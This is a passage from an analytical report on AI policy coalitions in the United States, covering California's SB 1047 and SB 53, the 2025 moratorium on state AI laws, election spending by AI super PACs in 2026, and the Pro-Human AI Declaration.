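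People also have to believe that political action can help. In focus groups run alongside the message test, participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues still recommend jobs as a campaign theme, and their scores support that, but a message can score well in a test without getting people to take political action.

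To find the people most likely to act, the same researchers sorted respondents to Seismic's five-country survey into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and society. One promising group, the World Guardians, represents about 31 million people. Its members vote, sign petitions, worry about climate change more than average and tend to distrust AI developers, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. Another, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, represents about 20 million people who use AI eagerly, protest more often than average and fear for their own white-collar jobs. Both groups hold several of the concerns that a coalition would combine. Their activism is self-reported, though, and people often overstate how much they vote and protest.

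How people vote depends on the candidates as well as on their concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times. Voters who want AI under human control can't easily vote for that if the candidates seem equally good or bad on it. In NBC's November exit poll, many voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. That poll is closer to actual behaviour, but it relies on voters' own accounts of their reasons and doesn't separate AI from data centres.

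There is even less evidence on donations, and average opinion may be misleading. In a hypothetical example, two messages are each shown to 1,000 people. The first persuades 700 people, one of whom donates, while the second persuades only 100, five of whom donate. Warnings about extinction could work like the second message, since the activists who went on hunger strike in 2025 were responding to them. Average results from a message test would not show this. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that researchers track donations and membership over time, which would show whether people who rank jobs first are also the ones who donate and turn up.

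## Alliances over AI laws and the 2026 elections

Since 2024, performers, unions, parents' groups, state officials and AI safety groups have been on the same side of several fights over AI legislation. In California, they got a strict safety bill through the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. In Congress, they helped defeat a ban on state AI laws, then had to keep opposing new attempts to block those laws. In the 2026 elections, wealthy supporters and opponents of regulation spent money to influence the same policy questions.

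### California's two safety bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced models of the time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version that Assembly members considered that June. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2028, an accredited outside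 auditor would also have to certify that the developer had complied.

Three organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies on catastrophic risk, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) spoke for young people, and Economic Security California Action works on incomes and corporate power. A hearing transcript on CalMatters shows Wiener introducing witnesses from Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill also promised a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which Wiener said would let startups, researchers and community groups help develop AI. This gave partners who weren't mainly worried about catastrophe a provision of their own to support. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists labour organisations and technology companies among the supporters.

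The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had a different priority that year. In TheWrap's *California Senate Passes AI Protection Bill Endorsed by SAG-AFTRA*, the union calls AB 2602, which requires a performer's permission for a digital replica, one of its "top legislative priorities". Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill and a second one on replicas, but the actors went on campaigning for SB 1047, the safety bill. According to a copy of a Verge report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, Hollywood figures thanked Newsom for the two laws and urged him to sign SB 1047 too, writing that it was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone. The National Organization for Women also asked him to sign. Letters like these take little effort, but the actors already had what they most wanted, so they weren't offering support in exchange for help with their own bills.

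Most of the AI industry opposed the bill, as did former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and eight of California's Democrats in Congress. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could get an exemption only by judging a model's dangers before training it. It also argued that companies can't shut down copies of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Assembly committee dropped the exemption and limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Some academics still opposed the bill, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought it would discourage companies from releasing the open models that university researchers depend on.

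The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it in August with 48 votes in favour. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He had granted the actors' main request but refused that of the safety groups. The alliance's breadth had helped in the legislature, or at least hadn't hurt, but it didn't address Newsom's objection to the bill's design.

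Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and in 2025 Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, as of June 2024 | SB 53, as of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on companies earning over $500 million a year |
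| Main duty | Assess the risk and put reasonable safeguards in place before release | Publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Not compulsory |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations | $1 million |
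| In both bills | Protection for whistleblowers; CalCompute | Protection for whistleblowers; CalCompute |

To reduce opposition to SB 53, Wiener dropped an earlier draft's compulsory audits, which would have begun in 2030, and its fines of up to $10 million. The final maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered by the bill's main duties. The bill kept one benefit for labour, three union seats on the 14-member body that would plan CalCompute, which required no concession from the safety groups.

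Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's fund as a sponsor. Unions, civil-society organisations, safety groups and Anthropic supported the new bill. Anthropic already published a safety plan of the kind SB 53 required, so it stood to lose little from a law that also bound its rivals. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry association, had opposed the bill outright but shifted to opposing it unless Wiener amended it further. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto of the earlier bill.

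Similar kinds of groups backed the two bills, but the bills' contents were very different. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what Newsom would accept than of the value of broad support. It fits Crosson and colleagues' finding that moderate bills advance further in Congress. An advocate could reasonably see SB 53 as proof that compromise works, or as evidence that the alliance won only after giving up the requirements that might have stopped a dangerous release.

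### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. The ban threatened many groups. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress against it because it would have stopped them from enforcing their states' laws. Child-safety advocates feared losing state rules on chatbots and social media. Musicians might have lost the protection for their voices in Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, told his large right-wing audience that the ban would free technology companies from any control. AI safety groups wanted states to be able to pass bills like SB 53 because Congress had passed nothing comparable.

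The ban's supporters, who included Senator Ted Cruz and much of the industry, argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The ban was part of a budget bill, which needed only 51 Senate votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. Even if all 47 Democrats opposed the ban, they needed four Republicans to join them to defeat it.

Cruz tried to prevent that with a deal. On 29 June he and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's likenesses, as long as those laws didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The exemptions covered what child-safety groups and Tennessee's musicians cared about most, but the ban would still have applied to laws like SB 53. The deal lasted about a day. Child-safety advocates and Bannon's side objected that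 the burden condition would let companies challenge the laws the deal was supposed to protect. Blackburn withdrew and proposed removing the ban altogether. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost, and other senators had no reason to publicly support a provision that was certain to fail. Opponents needed only four Republicans for a majority, and Blackburn's reversal did a great deal to secure them.

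Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, attributes the ban's defeat to popular hostility, which Bannon and Blackburn brought to the attention of other Republicans. He thinks this anger mattered so much because senators believed it was spontaneous. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he writes that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically in comparison to the Bannon-led push". He was arguing against a popular safety movement, so he had a reason to play down what organised safety groups achieved. Still, his account is plausible, because the Democrats were already opposed and a safety group with few conservative members could do little to win the remaining votes. Most of the credit belongs to Republicans who opposed their own party's bill, and to the child-safety advocates who turned down a partial concession. Safety groups were useful allies but probably weren't necessary.

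### Preemption after the Senate vote

Supporters of a single national rulebook then turned to methods that didn't need a Senate vote, so the alliance could not defeat them by persuading senators. The executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, has argued at each step that only Congress can override state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. By then Colorado had already replaced that law with a weaker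 one based on notices, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending.

The White House also opposed a Republican's bill in a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a former Google salesman in the Utah House, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and, for popular chatbots, child-protection plans. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary, with 69.5% of the vote. Many factors can decide a primary, but the White House's opposition to his bill did not keep him from winning.

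Offers aimed at single partners continued. The White House framework of March 2026 won SAG-AFTRA's praise for protecting voices and likenesses, but most other opponents of preemption remained opposed. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Fiefia was among 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year override. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

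On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill taken from the larger plan. It would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most powerful models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In exchange, states could not place new obligations on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules for companies that use AI rather than build it.

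This division would have given parents' groups and unions less reason than safety groups to fight the bill if Congress had voted on it in that form. Parents' groups would keep state laws on children's chatbots. Unions could still seek state laws on workplace surveillance, because employers use AI but don't usually build it. Safety groups could no longer win stronger versions of SB 53 from the states, though they would gain federal audits, which SB 53 had dropped. Broadband Breakfast raised the possibility that courts would read "developer" broadly, in which case the exceptions might protect less than they seemed to.

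That vote never took place. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president who still opposed regulation. Democrats won both houses in November, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline that turned the clause into a minimum standard, allowing stricter state laws to stand. The 40 organisations that wrote to Congress in May had asked for the same thing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. People in the safety movement worry about superintelligence partly because they expect it to come about in this way. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

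The alliance held against partial deals in 2025 and, apart from the actors' welcome for one part of the framework, largely held in 2026. It never faced a vote on a bill that exempted only some members. A disagreement was visible at a panel in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and was content to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Many parents' groups could accept that division, but a safety group could accept it only if it trusted the federal government to act on those risks.

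The industry's case is strongest on practical conflicts between state laws. At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pointed out that some states require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do it. Such conflicts cost small companies more than large ones, because small companies have fewer lawyers. The CCIA's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much weaker. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, an estimate that depends on the association's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

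### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation and one national rulebook, copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto political committee Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars opposing candidates it disliked and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future did, to oppose it.

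| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation; national rules that override the states' | Stricter safeguards |
| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; other safety advocates |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
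| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker that counted only $79 million across 68 congressional races. The gap probably reflects state races, transfers to other committees and spending that didn't name a candidate. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's own gifts went to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that it didn't use the money for elections. The company's millions therefore paid for other advocacy, though they may have freed other donors' money for campaigns.

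By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and $21.3 million of that, or 42%, was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's law on advanced AI, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten an author of a strict state law, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

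The result also hurt Leading the Future. Safety advocates organised in response, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Dozens of towns and cities voted on election day to restrict data centres, and anger about the centres made the industry's open support risky for candidates in close contests.

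Leading the Future's biggest gamble in the general election was South Carolina's Senate race, where two linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Republicans whom Leading the Future backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Democrats won almost everywhere that night, so AI alone can't explain these defeats. Leading the Future's 85% success rate is also weak evidence of influence, because most of its candidates would have won without it.

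It isn't clear that the winners will vote as Leading the Future hopes, either. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI laws. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". The group's spending bought it access to members of Congress, which is useful because it mostly wants them not to act.

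### Why safety money went to particular candidates

Public First backed several candidates for reasons clearly related to AI safety. Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado had all worked on major state AI laws, and Wiener and Rutinel won House seats. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Public First also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had proposed testing AI systems for nuclear dangers.

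Public First's reason for supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina House Democrat who co-chairs her party's commission on AI, is less clear. One of its committees spent more than $1.6 million to help her hold off a progressive challenger, Nida Allam (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Foushee's seat on the commission is a good reason to want her goodwill. But her statement after the election promised action on chatbots, transparency and technical standards, which interest parents and consumer groups at least as much as people who fear losing control of AI. Progressives who had hoped to ally with safety groups saw money from the AI industry help defeat one of their candidates.

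Another committee, the Guardrails Alliance, spent against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, and gave $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. Advocates of stricter rules helped remove one incumbent Democrat while protecting another. Public First's support for Republicans makes sense because its network wants laws to outlast a change of government, even when a particular Republican has a limited record on AI.

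NDTV Profit describes both large networks as pro-AI and funded mostly by technology money. A union member or an opponent of a local data centre might see little difference between them. Public First's spending reflects both concern about safety and the views of one AI company's founders and their friends on how far regulation should go. In both networks, donors decide where the money goes and partner organisations have no vote, so neither is a mixed alliance of the kind that fought the moratorium.

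Voters seem to have influenced candidates more than the networks did. By election day, two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who warn that AI might cause human extinction while they build bunkers. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of angry voters than of pro-AI spending. If he is right, safety groups will gain more from partners who can bring voters to a member's office than from a larger advertising fund.

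### Blocking laws and passing them

So far, mixed alliances seem to find it easier to block a law than to pass one. The moratorium's opponents only had to agree on removing one clause, while Wiener and his allies had to agree on thresholds, penalties, audits and definitions, each of which their opponents could attack separately.

Passing a law is also difficult because a bill must clear several stages. Suppose a federal bill has a 60% chance in the House, a 40% chance in the Senate if it gets that far, and a 50% chance of a signature after that. Its overall chance of becoming law is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12%. Opponents need to stop it at only one stage, and they can choose the one where they are strongest.

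That advantage extends beyond mixed alliances and the public-interest side. Companies needed only one governor to stop SB 1047, and the White House needed only one state senate to stop Utah's bill. Leading the Future can benefit too. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and the network, which has helped elect 41 members, may find enough of them willing to stall or weaken a bill.

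Opponents of preemption also have to block every new attempt. If each attempt had the same 12% chance of success as the invented bill above, and the attempts were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of five would succeed. An alliance that beats the first few attempts might lose interest before the last. Between July 2025 and December 2026, opponents faced a budget clause, several attempts to use the defence bill, an executive order, a White House framework, an agency statement and two House proposals. Congress hadn't passed any of the proposals that needed its vote, but the executive branch acted without a vote.

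Alliances have passed laws at the state level. California enacted SB 53, and Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 although the CCIA had asked him to veto it. One party controlled the government in both states, so supporters didn't need to win over the other party. The CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. That count covers AI bills of every kind, so it doesn't show how often bills backed by mixed alliances pass.

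The partners also gain different things from a successful block. Parents' groups and unions keep laws that already protect children or workers. Safety groups keep SB 53, which requires companies to describe their precautions but doesn't stop them from building anything. They also keep the chance to pass something stronger.

The Democrats' new majorities only slightly improve the prospects for a federal AI law. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans, one more Democrat than WilmerHale's earlier count but still four short of 60. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has more than two dozen members and chairs from both parties. Both parties'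 House leaders support limits on chip exports to China, partly because many Republicans want them for national security.

Trahan's bill shows how hard it will be to go further. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would keep the defenders of state laws together, since none of them would have to give up a state law they value. But it could also lose her the support of Obernolte, her Republican co-author. To become law, the bill would need the votes of at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature.

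## Joint declarations and joint protests

The groups that fought preemption did not have to agree on what AI companies may build. From October 2025, AI safety groups also asked other movements to endorse shared aims, including a ban on superintelligence. In London, some AI safety groups organised a march with campaigners who cared mostly about present harms.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

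In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* found nobody notable from Meta, OpenAI or Elon Musk's companies among the signatories.

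A month earlier, more than 200 researchers and officials had signed a call for "red lines" on AI. Engadget described it as a response to dangers already appearing, such as mass unemployment and human-rights abuses. Campaigners were still addressing superintelligence and other AI dangers in separate letters.

The Statement contained a single demand, so signatories knew what they were endorsing. But they signed as individuals, so no union or church had to defend the demand to its members. The institute sought the backing of organisations for its next project.

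### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute brought about 90 political, community and religious leaders to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. Guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge. Not knowing probably made it harder for anyone to decline because of who else was invited.

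The organisers date the meeting to 26–28 January, both on its web page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and in the Declaration the institute issued, but Attack of the Fanboy dates it to early January.

The meeting page lists 100 people, including 12 of the institute's staff and six from Worldview Studio, which helped run the event. The guests included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a policy manager from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, two staff members of the conservative Heritage Foundation and the technology editor of Bannon's programme, *War Room*. Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son died after a "choking challenge" spread on social media, also attended. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress wrote in his biography for the event that tensions between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" were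 counterproductive for both sides.

The institute deliberately left out the AI industry. Senior technology executives had attended its 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, and Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. The environmentalists in USCAP had included businesses and then conceded one provision after another to them. Nobody at the New Orleans meeting needed to weaken a clause to protect a product, but the text gave legislators no evidence that any company would accept it.

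Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA* reports that the institute convened the participants and facilitated the drafting. The participants worked on the text at several in-person meetings before the larger gathering in New Orleans ratified it. The institute alone wrote the preamble, which contains some of the most combative language, including a warning about an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Signatories of the January text need only agree with "the spirit" of the principles that follow.

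The institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), counts 33 principles, while Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34. The published text has 33: seven on human control, six on concentration of power, seven on protecting human experience, six on liberty and seven on the accountability of companies. Dawn's figure probably comes from the draft on the meeting page, which has 34 because it lists "Capability Honesty", a duty on companies to describe their systems accurately, under two headings.

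### What the Declaration asks for

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the Statement's ban on superintelligence almost word for word, but adds demands from other movements.

| Movement | Principles it could use | Demands the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Conditional ban on superintelligence; off-switches; review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems | Limits on computing power; an international agreement |
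| Parents and child safety | No exploiting of children's emotional attachment; testing of chatbots for suicide risk | Age verification |
| Unions | Broadly shared prosperity; democratic support for decisions about work | Collective bargaining; limits on surveillance by employers |
| Performers and artists | Labels on AI-generated content | Copyright; control over one's own voice and likeness |
| Faith groups and social conservatives | Protection for family and faith communities; no legal personhood for AI | Limits on AI in conventional weapons |
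| Civil rights and AI ethics | Liability for defects; rights over personal data | Discrimination; bias audits |
| Opponents of data centres | None specific to them | Energy; water; a halt to construction |
| Populists of left and right | No monopolies; no bailouts; no undue company influence over rules | Protection of state laws from preemption |

Some principles serve two movements at once. One is that executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems or ones causing catastrophic harm". A parents' group and a safety group can both campaign for it, and neither can easily drop the part that matters to the other.

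People can also support the same principle for unrelated reasons, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. A church might oppose legal personhood for AI because it believes that only humans have souls, while a consumer lawyer might oppose it for fear that companies would blame a legally separate machine for the harm it did.

Other principles are so broad that almost anyone could accept them. One requires AI to be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests", and another asks developers to prioritise "solving real problems". The word "pro-human" is just as broad. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, used the launch to condemn a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, spoke of harm to children, lost jobs and concentrated power.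 The Declaration therefore combines specific agreements with the kind of wording that Critch thinks holds conflationary alliances together.

The superintelligence principle sets fairly specific conditions for lifting a ban, but it doesn't define superintelligence or name anyone to judge when scientists have reached consensus. Since AI researchers disagree widely about whether they can control advanced systems, a strict reading would keep the ban in place for a long time, but a government that disliked the ban could appoint a friendly panel to announce a consensus.

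### What a cross-party text leaves out

None of the 33 principles mentions data centres, energy, copyright or discrimination. The principle closest to copyright is a right to have personal data deleted from training sets, which would not help a novelist whose published books a company had used. The principles also omit preemption, although opposing it was the demand with the widest support among the same movements.

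A coalition's breadth explains some of this. If each organisation vetoed one proposal in ten, and their objections were independent, 53% of proposals would survive in a group of six (0.9^6) and 28% in a group of 12. Real objections overlap, so a second conservative think tank would remove few proposals that the first had accepted. Most of the loss comes when a new camp joins, which is also when the coalition becomes more impressive to legislators.

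The most likely reason for the silence on discrimination is a partisan dispute over disparate impact liability, which civil-rights groups want and many conservatives oppose. The subject had advocates on the guest list, including the head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose work covers "algorithmic justice", and the research director of Black in AI Safety and Ethics.

Data centres divide people differently, with populists on both left and right opposing them and some unions hoping to build them. The guest list also names no environmental organisation, so there may have been nobody to insist on the subject. Party differences are least able to explain the omission of copyright, because artists have allies in both parties. SAG-AFTRA was content to leave disputes over training to the courts, and few of the listed guests worked for artists' organisations, so the omission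 may have had as much to do with who was invited as with what the guests disagreed about.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the union federation's technology arm, signed the main text and published a supplementary statement on the same day. In it, the institute asked for what unions had not got from the main text, including stronger bargaining rights and protection for copyright and workers' civil rights. It also objected to the idea that AI adoption was inevitable. Such a supplement lets a partner sign without giving up its own priorities or forcing them on everyone else.

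The supplement is less useful to safety groups. It supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the five headings by name, but it doesn't mention superintelligence. If a legislator asked the federation to lobby for a ban, it could answer that the unions had endorsed "Keeping Humans in Charge".

### Who signed and who did not

The institute released the Declaration on 4 March 2026. The first organisations to sign included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed again as individuals. Other individual signatories included Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Dawn reported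 that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called the Declaration the first clear alternative with such a broad coalition behind it. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House regarded the institute's work as "doomerism" that would help China.

More than 40 organisations backed the text at its launch. The total later reached 313 organisations and 908 individuals, but these numbers overstate the organised support. The Future of Life Institute let any organisation apply through an online form, and the April list contained many one-person businesses, several duplicates and an organisation called "Self". The first 40 signatures came from unions, national faith bodies and established advocacy groups, and are better evidence of organised support than the next 270.

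Neither Heritage nor the ACLU was on the April list, and none of their three staff members who attended had signed as individuals. The ACLU may have stayed off partly because the declaration did not mention discrimination, and Heritage may not have wanted to oppose a Republican administration that favoured rapid development. It is also possible that their boards never considered signing.

Some AI safety organisations did not sign either. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and four people from the Center for AI Safety signed only as individuals. Counting the institutions represented at a meeting can therefore exaggerate how many have agreed to anything.

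Project Liberty Institute, part of a technology initiative founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, signed with a written reservation. It strongly supported the Declaration's vision but thought that the provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies "will need elaboration". This is a serious difficulty because companies and their critics argue mainly over the details of liability, such as who must prove fault and how much a developer has to pay, and the Declaration settles few of them.

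Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, was not on the April list but later signed and appeared among the most prominent names. *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* (Shehadi, 2025) had already reported his call for limits that would keep AI under human control. His support may be sincere, but it also means that the head of a large company's AI business could accept the text without it restricting what he does.

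### What the signatories did next

At first the Future of Life Institute mostly acted without the other signatories. In February it had started "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million that was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. On 9 March it announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Neither project required a coalition, though Hardin presents the Declaration as a "North Star" for a movement.

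The Declaration also didn't stop its signatories from taking different sides. The same month SAG-AFTRA signed, it welcomed part of the White House framework that would have preempted state laws. This didn't violate the Declaration, which contained no commitment on preemption. Safety groups that wanted help defending state laws needed a separate agreement, such as the workers' letter to Congress in May.

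Ekō, a campaigning organisation that claims 23 million members, promoted the text to a wider public through a petition, *Pro Human Declaration*. Its director, Emma Ruby-Sachs, had been in New Orleans. Ekō aimed to collect a million names to deliver to policymakers and company executives, and was still asking for names in November.

Ekō rewrote the case for the declaration to attract its own supporters. Its campaign page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), presents "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" as the main opponents and blames AI for rising energy and healthcare bills. The declaration's 33 principles do not mention energy costs. An omitted subject can thus return once each partner campaigns in its own words. Ekō's version could help recruit opponents of data centres, but a conservative group that had accepted the negotiated text might be surprised to find its name attached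 to this version.

The most durable result was the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced on 15 September. Tomicah Tillemann, who had signed the Declaration as president of Project Liberty Institute, became the coalition's chief executive, and Lara Galinsky, Project Liberty's head of partnerships and a guest in New Orleans, became its executive director. Both leaders came from the organisation that had signed with a reservation. McCourt and Aguirre were among the other founders.

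The coalition has the joint staff that the Declaration lacked, and it plans to work in five areas:

- coordinating policy at state, federal and international level
- designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair"
- cooperation among countries other than the United States and China
- testing messages that move people to act
- creating demand for better AI products

Superintelligence does not appear in any of the five descriptions. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Canadian research institute Mila, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network and Ergo Impact. None of them is a union, a church or a parents' group. The coalition's members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, which suggests it is strong in policy expertise. Health Care for America Now, by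 contrast, gave unions and community organisations seats on its steering committee and required each to commit money and staff. Without such commitments, a coalition can still coordinate experts, but it will find it harder to bring voters to a legislator's office.

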